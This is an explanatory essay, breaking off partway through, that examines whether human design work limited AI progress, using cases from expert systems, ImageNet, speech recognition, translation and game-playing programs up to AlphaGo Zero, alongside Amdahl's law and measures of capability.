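# Is human involvement the bottleneck in AI progress?

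## The claim, and how it can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced quickly since about 2012, when neural networks began to displace programs whose most important parts people had designed by hand. One explanation is that specialists could design only so many good parts in a year, and their pace no longer limited progress once computers learned those parts from data. People still do much of the work in AI research, which AI companies are now trying to automate. If human work held progress back before, removing more of it could speed progress up again.

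### Building an image classifier

A program that sorts photographs by the animal in them receives each photograph as a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each dot. Nobody knows how to write a rule that turns such a grid into the word "cat". In machine learning, a programmer instead writes a formula with many adjustable numbers and lets the computer set those numbers from examples. A neural network is a formula of this kind, made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own adjustable numbers, called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total, and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for each animal, and the program's answer is the animal with the highest score.

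Training sets the weights. The computer runs a labelled photograph through the network and measures how far the scores are from the right answer. It then calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this, often for millions of photographs. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers.

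The computer does all of this arithmetic, but people have to supply a good deal around it. A human design step is any part of the system that a person must devise or supply:

| Human design step | What a person does for the animal classifier |
|---|---|
| Task | Decides which animals the program should tell apart |
| Data and labels | Collects photographs and records the correct animal for each |
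| Features | In older systems, specifies measurements of the raw image, such as the direction of edges, for the program to learn from |
| Architecture | Chooses the number of layers, their size and how they connect |
| Objective | Chooses the formula for the error that training reduces |
| Tuning | Sets quantities such as how far each weight moves at a time, often by trial and error |
| Evaluation | Keeps some photographs back as a test and judges what the score is worth |
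| Choice of experiments | Looks at the results and decides what to try next |

Some other systems also need either worked examples to imitate, such as model answers or recorded expert games, or reward rules that score the system's own attempts.

### Four premises

The short essay *Machine Learning Eras and their Bottlenecks* gives a history of the field that fits the claim. In the 2000s, the quality of hand-designed features limited performance. In the 2010s, networks learned their own features, and the supply of human labels became the limit. In the 2020s, models learned from unlabelled data, which left a mismatch between what training rewarded and what users wanted. On this account, the field advanced when someone found a way to do without the limiting step, and never got far by improving the step itself.

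The claim breaks down into four premises:

1. Hand design limited progress.
2. Deep learning removed much of that hand design.
3. Progress sped up for that reason.
4. Removing the human steps that remain would speed it up again.

Hand design was probably not the bottleneck if hand-designed systems were improving as fast as the learned systems that replaced them, or would have gained as much from extra data and computing power ("compute").

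Deep learning may also have shifted design work to other tasks instead of reducing it. A team that stops designing edge detectors but spends as many years designing layers, cleaning data and writing reward rules has saved little work. *Machine Learning Eras and their Bottlenecks* describes roughly this shift, from feature engineers to labellers and architects and then to demonstrators, although it treats each role as more abstract than the last. Evidence that each improvement still took as many hours of design work as before would count against the second premise.

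Cause is harder to establish, because so much changed at once. *Machine Learning Eras and their Bottlenecks* notes that each era used more compute than the one before, so the faster pace after 2012 may have come more from added compute than from abandoning hand-designed features. The third premise would be weaker if the pace stayed the same when a human step disappeared, or if learned systems lost their advantage once researchers gave them and hand-designed systems the same data and compute. In a middle case, hand-designed systems could make little use of extra compute and learned systems could use a lot of it. Removing the human step would then have mattered, but only because compute was growing.

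The fourth premise is a forecast. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) list four frictions that could keep it from coming true. Discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Experiments need compute, and models need data. Some research tasks may resist automation. And some processes take a long time whether people or AI systems run them, such as training runs, which can last three months or more. They judge that automation could overcome these frictions, but call the evidence preliminary and mixed. The clearest evidence against the premise would be a company that handed most of its research to AI systems and saw its models improve no faster than before.

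### What makes something a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits progress, so that adding more of the other inputs gains little. We can find it by increasing one input at a time, holding the rest fixed, and measuring the change in output. For example, compute is the bottleneck in a laboratory whose ten researchers think of twenty worthwhile experiments a week but have only enough chips to run five. Doubling the number of researchers would gain almost nothing, while doubling the chips would double the number of experiments run.

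To show why a larger automated workforce could matter, Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's human researchers were ten times fewer or slower. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that researchers are in short supply now. If the imaginary laboratory went from ten researchers to one, it would have ideas for only two experiments a week, and its output would fall by more than half. Yet adding researchers to the original ten would not increase its output.

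Amdahl's law puts numbers on the gain from speeding up one part of a process. The computer architect Gene Amdahl presented the argument behind it in 1967, to explain why adding processors speeds up a program less than one might hope. Applied to research, it reads:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of project time spent on human work, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. If a 100-day project consists of 60 days of human work and 40 days of waiting for computers, making the human work ten times faster cuts that work to 6 days but leaves the 40 days of waiting. The project then takes 46 days, a speedup of about 2.2. If human work had taken up 90 of the 100 days, the same improvement would have cut the project to 19 days, a speedup of about 5.3.

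Even if human work took no time, the other days would remain, so the speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − p). That limit is 2.5 when p is 0.6, and 10 when p is 0.9. When p is low, the gains are small. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes a research project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time, and points out that doing both a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

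The 46-day project also shows how a bottleneck moves. Human work now takes up 6 of the 46 days, or 13%. Making that work ten times faster again would save about five days, a speedup of only 1.13 times, so any large further speedup has to come from reducing the waiting time. In other cases, the part that remains slow can be the human work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) describes a task in which AI does most of the work but the part that needs human judgement cannot be sped up.

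The formula assumes that the steps follow one another and that the project still needs all of them in the same amounts. But research teams write code while experiments run, and choosing better experiments can reduce the number they have to run. A reply in the forum thread *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* says that excellent choices of experiment could make up for some slowness elsewhere, but that the slowest step can still hold back the whole project. Economists call the degree to which one input can replace another the elasticity of substitution, and Amdahl's law is the strict case in which no substitution is possible.

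People may also respond to a faster step by doing more of it. Gustafson's law, a 1988 reply to Amdahl, holds the time available fixed and lets the amount of work grow. If a team still spends 60% of its time on human work, and that work is now ten times faster, the team does 0.4 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.4 times as much work as before. Whether it also makes 6.4 times as much progress depends on what the extra work is worth. For example, the AI company Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. That doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analyzed this figure using standard economic assumptions and supposing that a line of code was worth as much as before. He still concluded that coding agents alone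 had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

### A jump or a change of rate

Removing a human step can produce a jump, which is a one-time gain above the earlier trend, or a change of rate, which makes the trend steeper from then on. If a capability score rises by 6 points a year, a 10-point jump puts it 10 points above its old course, and the lead is still 10 points five years later. If the yearly rise instead goes from 6 points to 14, the score is 8 points ahead after one year and 40 ahead after five. Swapping hand-designed features for better learned ones could produce only a jump, with some new bottleneck then returning progress to its old pace. Removing a step changes the rate only if that step was also slowing down every later improvement.

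A one-off jump and a steeper trend can happen together. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, fitted separate lines to ordinary language models and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On three of four measures, it found both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep for reasoning models. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the acceleration in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, so the date of a bend in a fitted line is weak evidence about what caused it.

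In its strongest form, the fourth premise requires a self-sustaining acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, defines this as a growth rate that keeps rising as AI improves, with compute and human staff held fixed. For this to happen in Tadepalli's model, AI systems have to take over a growing share of research tasks; otherwise the tasks left to people limit progress, as in Amdahl's law. They also have to get more research done per unit of compute; otherwise a fixed stock of chips is spread more and more thinly over the tasks they take on.

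### Measuring the pace

Testing the claim requires knowing whether progress sped up, but every common measure of progress has a flaw that can falsely show a change of pace or hide a real one.

Accuracy, the share of test questions that a system gets right, cannot exceed 100%, so steady progress can look like a slowdown. Suppose a classifier's error rate halves every year, from 32% to 16%, 8% and 4%. Its accuracy rises by 16 points, then 8, then 4, but on a logarithmic scale of the error rate, each halving is an equal step and the line is straight. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy levelled off after 2012 while the logarithm of the error rate kept improving steadily. Once the remaining errors are mostly wrong labels in the test, though, a further halving means little. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes another problem,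 the usual cycle in which systems master a test, someone writes a harder one, and the new scores cannot be compared with the old.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, avoid the ceiling by scoring players against each other. The difference between two ratings gives the expected result, so a player 100 points ahead should score about 64%, and one 400 points ahead about 91%. The scale has no true zero, so a rating of 3,000 is not twice as good as 1,500. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that the units mean nothing beyond the chance of beating others. A program can gain hundreds of points by no longer blundering. When play is nearly perfect, almost every game is a draw, so ratings bunch together.

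The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score. Its model uses an S-shaped curve to predict a system's result on a test from the gap between the system's capability and the test's difficulty, and it estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together. Because the tests overlap, the index can compare systems that never took the same test. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 points a year among other models.

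The size of an ECI point depends on the curve, however. The model assumes that, on a test of standard steepness, going from 27% to 50% counts as much as going from 73% to 88%. The mix of tests also matters. Lewis notes that many of the tests added since 2024 cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best, and suggests that this could account for some of the apparent acceleration. Lewis calls the case for this explanation far from conclusive, but it fits one of Epoch AI's own results. The fourth measure in Epoch AI's comparison, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

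METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs an AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is one half. It measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI system works. A horizon of about two hours doesn't mean the system succeeds at everything shorter. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

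Most of METR's tasks are self-contained problems in software, machine learning or cybersecurity that a computer can grade. The people it timed had no background in the particular project, so they were probably slower than staff who know it. Even after METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks, only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. The human times also contain errors. One rough estimate from METR (2026) is that correcting for them could cut the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though the cut could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

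The choice of scale can also change how large an advance appears. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. Lewis observes that if capability rises in proportion to minutes, that single new version was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a scale that counts doublings, the increase was about 1.3 doublings.

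## From hand-designed to learned features, up to 2016

### Expert systems

Many of the first AI programs that companies used, around 1980, learned nothing from data. An expert system stored a specialist's knowledge as a list of if-then rules, and a general-purpose program applied whichever rules fitted the case. To write the rules, a knowledge engineer interviewed the specialist, ran the system on sample cases and asked the specialist what was wrong with the results. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who helped build the first expert systems, called this work the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. It was slow because much of what specialists know comes to mind only when they see a wrong answer.

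The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation began using an expert system called R1, later renamed XCON, in 1980. R1 checked that the parts a customer had ordered would work together, added any that were missing, and drew diagrams showing where each part went. Digital let customers combine parts freely, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. Several attempts to write an ordinary program for the job had failed.

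John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built a prototype of R1 with about 250 rules in three months. One rule required R1 to check for panel space if it was placing circuit boards, the next board was of a certain type, and a suitable rack had enough free slots. The prototype could handle simple orders. McDermott then gave it harder ones and took the results to Digital's experts. Each complaint led to several new rules, because an expert explaining one mistake usually thought of related cases. Five months later R1 had about 750 rules. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott recalls his surprise that special situations took twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

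All this took less than one person-year. Maintenance was the larger burden later, because Digital kept changing its products. Polit, writing from inside the company in *R1 And Beyond*, judged that maintenance was probably the largest cost of such a system. Digital's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain XCON themselves. The company later trained maintainers with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. In *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) counted 6,200 rules after seven years, with about half changing every year, or roughly 12 rule changes every working day. They found the system increasingly difficult to change. Wright (1993) cites a similar estimate from Digital, that 40–50% of the system's product knowledge changed each year.

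People were the bottleneck for XCON. A faster computer would not have produced more rules, and XCON could not learn from the thousands of orders it processed. A learned system would also have needed updating, though, because past orders would not have included Digital's new parts.

### Image recognition before and after AlexNet

By 2010, vision researchers had mostly given up writing rules for recognising objects. Their programs learned the final decision from labelled photographs, but people still specified what the program should measure. A typical program worked in four steps:

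1. It took many small patches from all over the photograph.
2. It described each patch with SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), a hand-designed feature that David Lowe published in its best-known form in 2004. SIFT divides a patch into 16 squares and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each square. The result is a list of 16 × 8 = 128 numbers, which changes little when the lighting does.
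3. It compared the patches with a stock of typical patches and summarised the differences in one long list of numbers for the whole photograph.
4. A simple classifier scored each category with a weighted sum of the numbers in that list.

HOG (histograms of oriented gradients), another popular feature, counts edge directions in much the same way over a regular grid. Researchers often used it to find pedestrians.

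The computer learned the typical patches and the classifier's weights from data, but it could not learn new kinds of measurement. Basic SIFT ignores colour, for instance, so a classifier given only SIFT numbers could not learn to tell a lemon from a lime by colour.

The ImageNet challenge, an annual contest that began in 2010, let researchers compare such programs directly. Every team trained its program on the same set of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and all the programs took the same test. The main score was the top-5 error, the share of test photographs for which the right label was not among a program's five guesses. The 2010 winner combined SIFT with another hand-designed feature and had a top-5 error of 28.2%.

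In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional neural network, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. Its input was the raw red, green and blue values of each photograph. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across the image. Each grid responds wherever a particular pattern appears, and later layers detect patterns among those responses. Training adjusts all the layers together. The first layer usually learns to detect edges and patches of colour, because that helps the later layers reduce the error. AlexNet had 60 million weights, and the team trained it on graphics processors (GPUs), which were made for video games and can do many multiplications at once.

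| Step | Typical system of 2010 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small patches | Designed by people | Learned |
| Summarising the whole photograph | Method designed by people, typical patches learned | Learned, within layers that people laid out |
| Scoring the categories | Learned | Learned, together with everything before it |
| Choosing the stages or layers | People | People |
| Tuning | People | People |
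| Labelling the photographs | People | People |

The tuning included dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), online workers labelled more than 14 million photographs for the full ImageNet collection, from which the contest drew its 1.2 million.

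AlexNet's error was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features. The table shows the winner's error each year, using figures from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) up to 2014, the textbook for 2015, and ImageNet's official results for 2016.

| Year | Winning top-5 error | Fall from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
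| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 47% |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 16% |

Hand-designed systems seem to have stalled by 2012. The best of them, that year's runner-up, did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, although the comparison is rough because the organisers had changed some of the categories. The runner-up had the same training photographs as AlexNet, so data alone can't explain the ten-point gap between them. When the Toronto team added more ImageNet photographs, AlexNet's error fell only to 15.3%.

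These figures look more like a faster rate of improvement than a one-time jump. The error fell by 36% in 2012, then by an average of 35% a year over the next four years. However, the contest had run only twice before AlexNet, so the earlier rate is based on a single year-to-year change.

More people also worked on the problem. The contest attracted 24 teams in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and 36 in 2014. Almost all of them used convolutional networks and focused on designing the architecture. ResNet, the 2015 winner, had 152 layers, compared with AlexNet's eight, and was the first winner to beat the error of about 5% that the textbook gives for a trained person. The faster pace after 2012 therefore came with more human design work, but on architectures rather than features.

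### Speech

A speech recogniser of about 2010 first cut the sound into very short slices and measured the energy of each in a few dozen frequency bands, which engineers had spaced to match human hearing. An acoustic model then scored how well each slice fitted each of thousands of fragments of speech sounds, representing each fragment as a mixture of bell curves that the computer had fitted to recordings. A hidden Markov model, a standard way of handling sequences, joined the fragments into words using a pronunciation dictionary, and a language model gave higher scores to common word sequences. Engineers also added corrections by hand for differences between voices, such as stretching or squeezing the frequency scale to allow for the size of the speaker's vocal tract.

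At first, deep networks replaced only the bell curves. *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Yu, Seltzer and colleagues, 2013) compared the two kinds of acoustic model on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. Both were trained on the same 309 hours of speech. The word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken) fell from 23.6% with bell curves to 17.0% with a deep network.

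A network with only one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) did little better than the bell curves, even when Yu and colleagues made it very wide. Its error was 22.1%, compared with 23.6% for the bell curves and 17.1% for the deep network, so the gain came mainly from stacking layers. The deep network also made much of the hand-built correction for different speakers unnecessary, apparently because it had learned by itself to ignore most differences between voices. Two such corrections together cut the bell curves' error to 20.4%, but the deep network's only to 16.4%.

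It could do that only for differences that appeared in its training data. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a network on high-quality recordings of spoken web searches. Its error was 27.5% on similar recordings and 53.5% on versions with the high frequencies removed, as on a telephone line. After they removed the high frequencies from part of the training data, the error on telephone-quality recordings fell to 29.3%. An engineer no longer had to design a correction for telephone sound, but someone had to notice that the training data lacked recordings of that kind.

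*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) reviews twenty years of Switchboard results. The error rate was 43% in 1995 and 19.3% in 2000, a result the Cambridge University team credited to "careful engineering". With deep networks, several groups could easily reach 12–14% using much simpler systems, and IBM's more elaborate system reached 8.0%. A year later, *The IBM 2016 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2016) reported 6.6%.

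The error thus fell by about 15% a year in the late 1990s and by about 6% a year from 2000 to 2015, a period that includes the first years of deep learning. These rates are approximate because the systems differed in their training data. Still, hand-designed recognisers improved about as fast in the late 1990s as IBM's deep networks did between 2015 and 2016. If hand design held speech recognition back, it did so mainly after 2000, when the easier improvements had run out.

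The best systems still needed a lot of expert work. IBM's 2016 system combined three kinds of network, one of which still used hand-built speaker corrections. Its designers asked whether speech expertise was still necessary, or whether one could "simply point a neural net to the audio and transcripts". *Direct Acoustics-to-Word Models for English Conversational Speech Recognition* (2017) tested something close to this, using a single network that turned sound directly into words without a separate language model. The network's error rate was 13.0%, compared with 9.6% for one that recognised speech sounds and relied on a language model. Direct networks need orders of magnitude more data. An earlier one had come close to the best systems after training on about 125,000 hours of speech from YouTube, roughly 400 times as much as Yu and colleagues used.

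It was also unclear whether machines had caught up with people at transcribing speech. In 2016 Microsoft researchers announced that their system matched human transcribers on the Switchboard test. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), from IBM, disputed this, partly because many of the test speakers also appeared in the training data, which made the systems look better than they were.

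### Translation

Translation had already gone through a similar change. Before 2016, Google's system learned from large collections of translated text which phrases in one language correspond to which in another, instead of depending on grammar rules written by linguists. Other components put the phrases in order and checked that the result read well. People had designed those components and how they fitted together.

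In 2016 Google replaced the separate components of its translation system with one large neural network. One part of the network converted the original sentence into lists of numbers, and another part used them to produce the translation piece by piece. People still chose the architecture and gathered the translated text used to train it.

Human raters saw a large improvement, but scores on BLEU, the usual automatic measure, show no clear trend. On the human ratings, Google's network closed roughly 60–87% of the gap between Google's older system and human translators, depending on the languages. BLEU runs from 0 to 1 and counts how many words and short phrases a translation shares with one by a human translator. The network scored about 0.40 from English to French and 0.26 from English to German. The best systems in a 2012 contest had scored about 0.4 from Arabic to English, but scores for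 different languages and texts aren't comparable.

### Progress in other fields

If hand design had been the main limit throughout AI, deep learning should have sped up progress in most fields. In 2017 the writer and researcher Sarah Constantin checked whether it had by plotting performance over time in a range of fields.

| Field | Trend when deep learning arrived |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | Jump in 2012 |
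| Speech recognition | Jump in 2011 |
| Translation | Better human ratings, no clear gain in BLEU |
| Chess | No gain; ratings had risen fairly steadily without it |
| Go | Much stronger play, but with far more hardware and data |
| Atari games | No earlier systems to compare with |
| Answering questions, recognising paraphrases, solving word analogies | No clear gain over the earlier trend |

The only large jump in chess program ratings came in 2008, with faster hardware and a program that used no deep learning. Giraffe, a 2015 chess program that used deep learning, played about as well as the best programs of the late 1990s. Programs without deep learning had improved steadily at word analogies until they matched the average American college applicant. Constantin speculated that deep learning might work better on sights and sounds than on symbols.

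She first wrote that progress in image recognition was slowing, but later corrected this because the apparent slowdown came only from the ceiling on accuracy. She found that the error rate fell roughly steadily on a logarithmic scale from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012. In the table above, the drop in the winning error in 2012 doesn't stand out from those in the years after it, so a lasting change in the rate of improvement seems at least as good a description as a one-time jump.

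Her comparison is limited because she judged trends by eye, from whatever results were available, and neural networks had only just reached some of the language tests. Her conclusions about language and strategy games also held only briefly, since learned systems later overtook the older ones in both. Still, the uneven pattern up to 2016 suggests that hand design did not limit every field. Chess programs got better with each generation of chips, because a faster chip lets a program look further ahead even if people wrote its rules for judging a position. Faster chips helped a SIFT system much less, because it kept making the same measurements. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" used cases like these to argue generally for methods that keep improving as compute grows.

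Constantin also could not tell whether the jumps in vision and speech were larger than the extra computing power would have produced anyway.

### Were faster chips the reason?

The main ideas behind AlexNet were more than twenty years old. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits from American postal codes, adjusting its weights much as the Toronto team later did. AlexNet had about 6,000 times as many weights and 160 times as many training images. LeCun's network needed some human preparation that AlexNet did not. Contractors for the Postal Service had already found the postal code on each envelope and made a first attempt at separating its digits (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989).

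Speech recognition has a similar history. Researchers first used neural networks as acoustic models more than twenty years before the boom. According to *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014), slow computers and scarce training data severely limited progress with them, so most researchers kept refining the bell-curve systems.

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network to see how much of the later progress had come from better ideas and how much from bigger machines. The original had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 digits. Training took three days on a workstation in 1989 and 90 seconds on his laptop. The original data no longer exist, so he used shrunken digits from a similar collection. The original network got 5.0% of 2,007 test digits wrong, and his copy got 4.09% wrong. He then added modern changes one at a time, keeping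 the earlier ones, and separately tried using about seven times as much data.

| Version | Test error | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 4.09% | 82 |
| + modern error formula for choosing among categories | 4.38% | 87 |
| + modern method of adjusting the weights | 3.59% | 72 |
| + training images shifted by up to one pixel, more training | 2.19% | 43 |
| + dropout, a simpler function in each unit, more training | 1.59% | 32 |
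| Rebuilt 1989 network with seven times the data | 2.74% | 54 |
| All the changes with seven times the data | 1.25% | 24 |

Better ideas cut a tiny network's mistakes by about 60% with no new data, while seven times the data cut them by about a third. So in 1989 the field lacked ideas as well as chips and data.

But the changes also made training take almost four times as long, which would have been nearly twelve days on a 1989 computer. Karpathy knew in advance which ideas were likely to work and could try each in minutes, whereas a researcher in 1989 would have had to find them by trial and error, waiting days for each result. Slow computers therefore probably delayed the discovery of these ideas too. After these changes, Karpathy found few others that helped, and concluded that much further progress would have needed a larger network and a faster computer. Some important later inventions,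 such as the shortcut connections that made ResNet's 152 layers trainable, matter only in networks far bigger than anyone could train in 1989.

Karpathy gives most of the credit for AlexNet to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and disks larger, and who built the image search engine and online labour market behind ImageNet. Their work seems to explain the timing of AlexNet, but other teams could also buy GPUs. One of the 2011 ImageNet winners used a GPU to train the classifier in a system built on SIFT. The chips helped AlexNet much more because all its layers could learn from the extra computation.

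### Or larger datasets?

Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, offered a different explanation in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*. For each of six famous advances, he looked up when the main algorithm was first proposed and when the main dataset became available.

| Advance | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
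| Deep Blue beats the world chess champion, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies images at near-human level, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 | 2 |

The algorithms were about 18 years old on average and the datasets were less than three, so Wissner-Gross suggested that datasets had been the limiting factor. On this view, useful algorithms go unused until someone collects the right data.

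The comparison is suggestive but weak. He chose the cases from the "most publicized" advances of the past thirty years, which leaves out every good dataset that produced no breakthrough. He also gave the algorithms early dates. He counted GoogLeNet as a 25-year-old algorithm because it descends from early convolutional networks, although Google's researchers designed its arrangement of layers for the 2014 contest. If it were dated from that design, the algorithm would be newer than the dataset. Some of the datasets were also the tests, so nobody could have reached near-human accuracy on ImageNet, for example, before ImageNet existed.

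The comparison also omits chips, although the fast chips behind each advance were usually new too, so the same method could just as easily have pointed to them. For example, Deep Blue ran on hundreds of processors that IBM had designed for chess. One of the six cases is itself doubtful. Wissner-Gross counts spontaneous speech recognition as having reached human level in 1994, but in 1995 a good system still got 43% of the words wrong in Switchboard's telephone conversations, where IBM estimated human error at about 4%.

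The ImageNet contest's object detection task offers a more direct test. Programs had to find and name every object in a picture, and the organisers enlarged the training set between 2013 and 2014. A team from the University of Amsterdam ran its 2013 program on both sets. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* reports that the new data alone raised the program's score from 22.6 to 26.3 out of 100. The team's improved 2014 program scored 32.0 on the larger set, so better methods added more that year than extra data did. But the increase in data was modest, and the comparison doesn't show what would have happened without a large dataset to begin with. A network with 60 million weights would probably have done badly on a few thousand photographs.

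### The limit in each field

In expert systems, people were the limit. XCON's knowledge could grow only as fast as trained staff could write and revise its rules.

In image recognition, the bottleneck changed over time. For two decades after 1989, a shortage of fast chips and labelled photographs was the main limit on neural networks, and removing hand-designed features earlier would have helped little. By about 2010 both were available, but teams that still designed features by hand gained little from them. Human design had become the bottleneck, and AlexNet removed it. The gain was so large only because faster chips and more data had become available.

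Speech recognition developed in much the same way, and the evidence against the older acoustic models is stronger in speech because Yu and colleagues kept the training data fixed. People still designed most of the rest of the recogniser. Systems without these hand-designed parts needed far more recordings, so data became the next limit.

In translation, collections of translated text had already replaced most hand-written rules. Google's network removed the remaining hand-designed stages and did well with human raters, but none of the results described here compare the two kinds of system with equal data and compute, so it's unclear how much those stages had been holding translation back. The evidence up to 2016 doesn't show what limited progress on the other language tasks. Deep learning had not yet helped much with them, possibly for lack of data, compute or suitable architectures.

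In chess, compute was the main limit on progress for most of this period. Programs with hand-written rules kept improving as chips got faster, and the first attempt to learn those rules from data did not beat the hand-written ones.

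## Game programs without human examples, and the dispute they fed, 2016–2019

In 2016 the best chess programs still judged positions with hand-written rules, and the best Go program had learned from human games. By the end of 2017 a single method had beaten leading programs in both games without either. DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, removed the human contributions one at a time over about four years. It published match results at each stage, which allow a rough estimate of how much each contribution had helped.

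### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

A program for chess or Go chooses a move by looking ahead. It considers a move, the possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on, forming a branching tree of possible games. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, and a game lasts about 80 moves, counting both players. In Go, where players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory, a position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150. No computer can follow such a tree to the end, so the program has to choose which moves to examine, stop early, and judge the positions it has reached.

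IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged positions by rules that people had written. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, attribute its success to several factors, including custom chess chips, many processors working in parallel and a complex formula for evaluating positions. At its peak the machine examined about 200 million positions a second. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen notes that judging them took a lot of chess knowledge, in the form of about 8,000 features. One concerned a rook blocked by a pawn of its own side. If that pawn could capture an enemy pawn, the rook received about half the value it would have had with a clear path. This rule was critical in the second game against Kasparov. Many other features came from experts who had studied the games that Deep Blue's predecessors lost, much as complaints from Digital's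 engineers had led to new rules for R1.

Nobody managed to do the same for Go. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the game is so subtle that no scientist found rules of thumb that worked. By 2015 the best Go programs instead used Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing it out to the end many times with fast, partly random moves and counting the wins. These programs reached strong amateur level, helped by hand-designed patterns that made the fast moves more sensible.

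DeepMind's AlphaGo, described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), added neural networks to this search. A policy network first learned to predict expert players' moves from 30 million positions on an online Go server. A copy of it then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. A value network then learned from 30 million of these self-play games to predict which player would win from a given position. During a match, the policy network picked out promising moves, and AlphaGo judged the resulting positions by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a fast playout.

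AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none, a result people had expected to be at least a decade away. An improved version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. The large improvement in Go therefore came while programs still learned from human examples. The change was that a network learned to judge positions, which people had been unable to write rules for.

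The human examples were also useful in AlphaGo's search. The copy that had practised against itself beat the purely imitative network in more than 80% of games, but the imitative network worked better inside the search. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied range of good moves, while practice had trained the copy to favour a single best one.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

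AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that receives the stones on the board and the most recent positions. It produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Its weights start at random, so at first it plays nonsense. Training repeats five steps:

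1. **Search.** Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows the tree downwards from the current position, always taking the move with the highest value of Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n). Q is the average result of that move so far, P is the probability the network gave it, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often it has tried all the moves in that position together, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network likes but the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network judges it, and that judgement updates the averages along the path.
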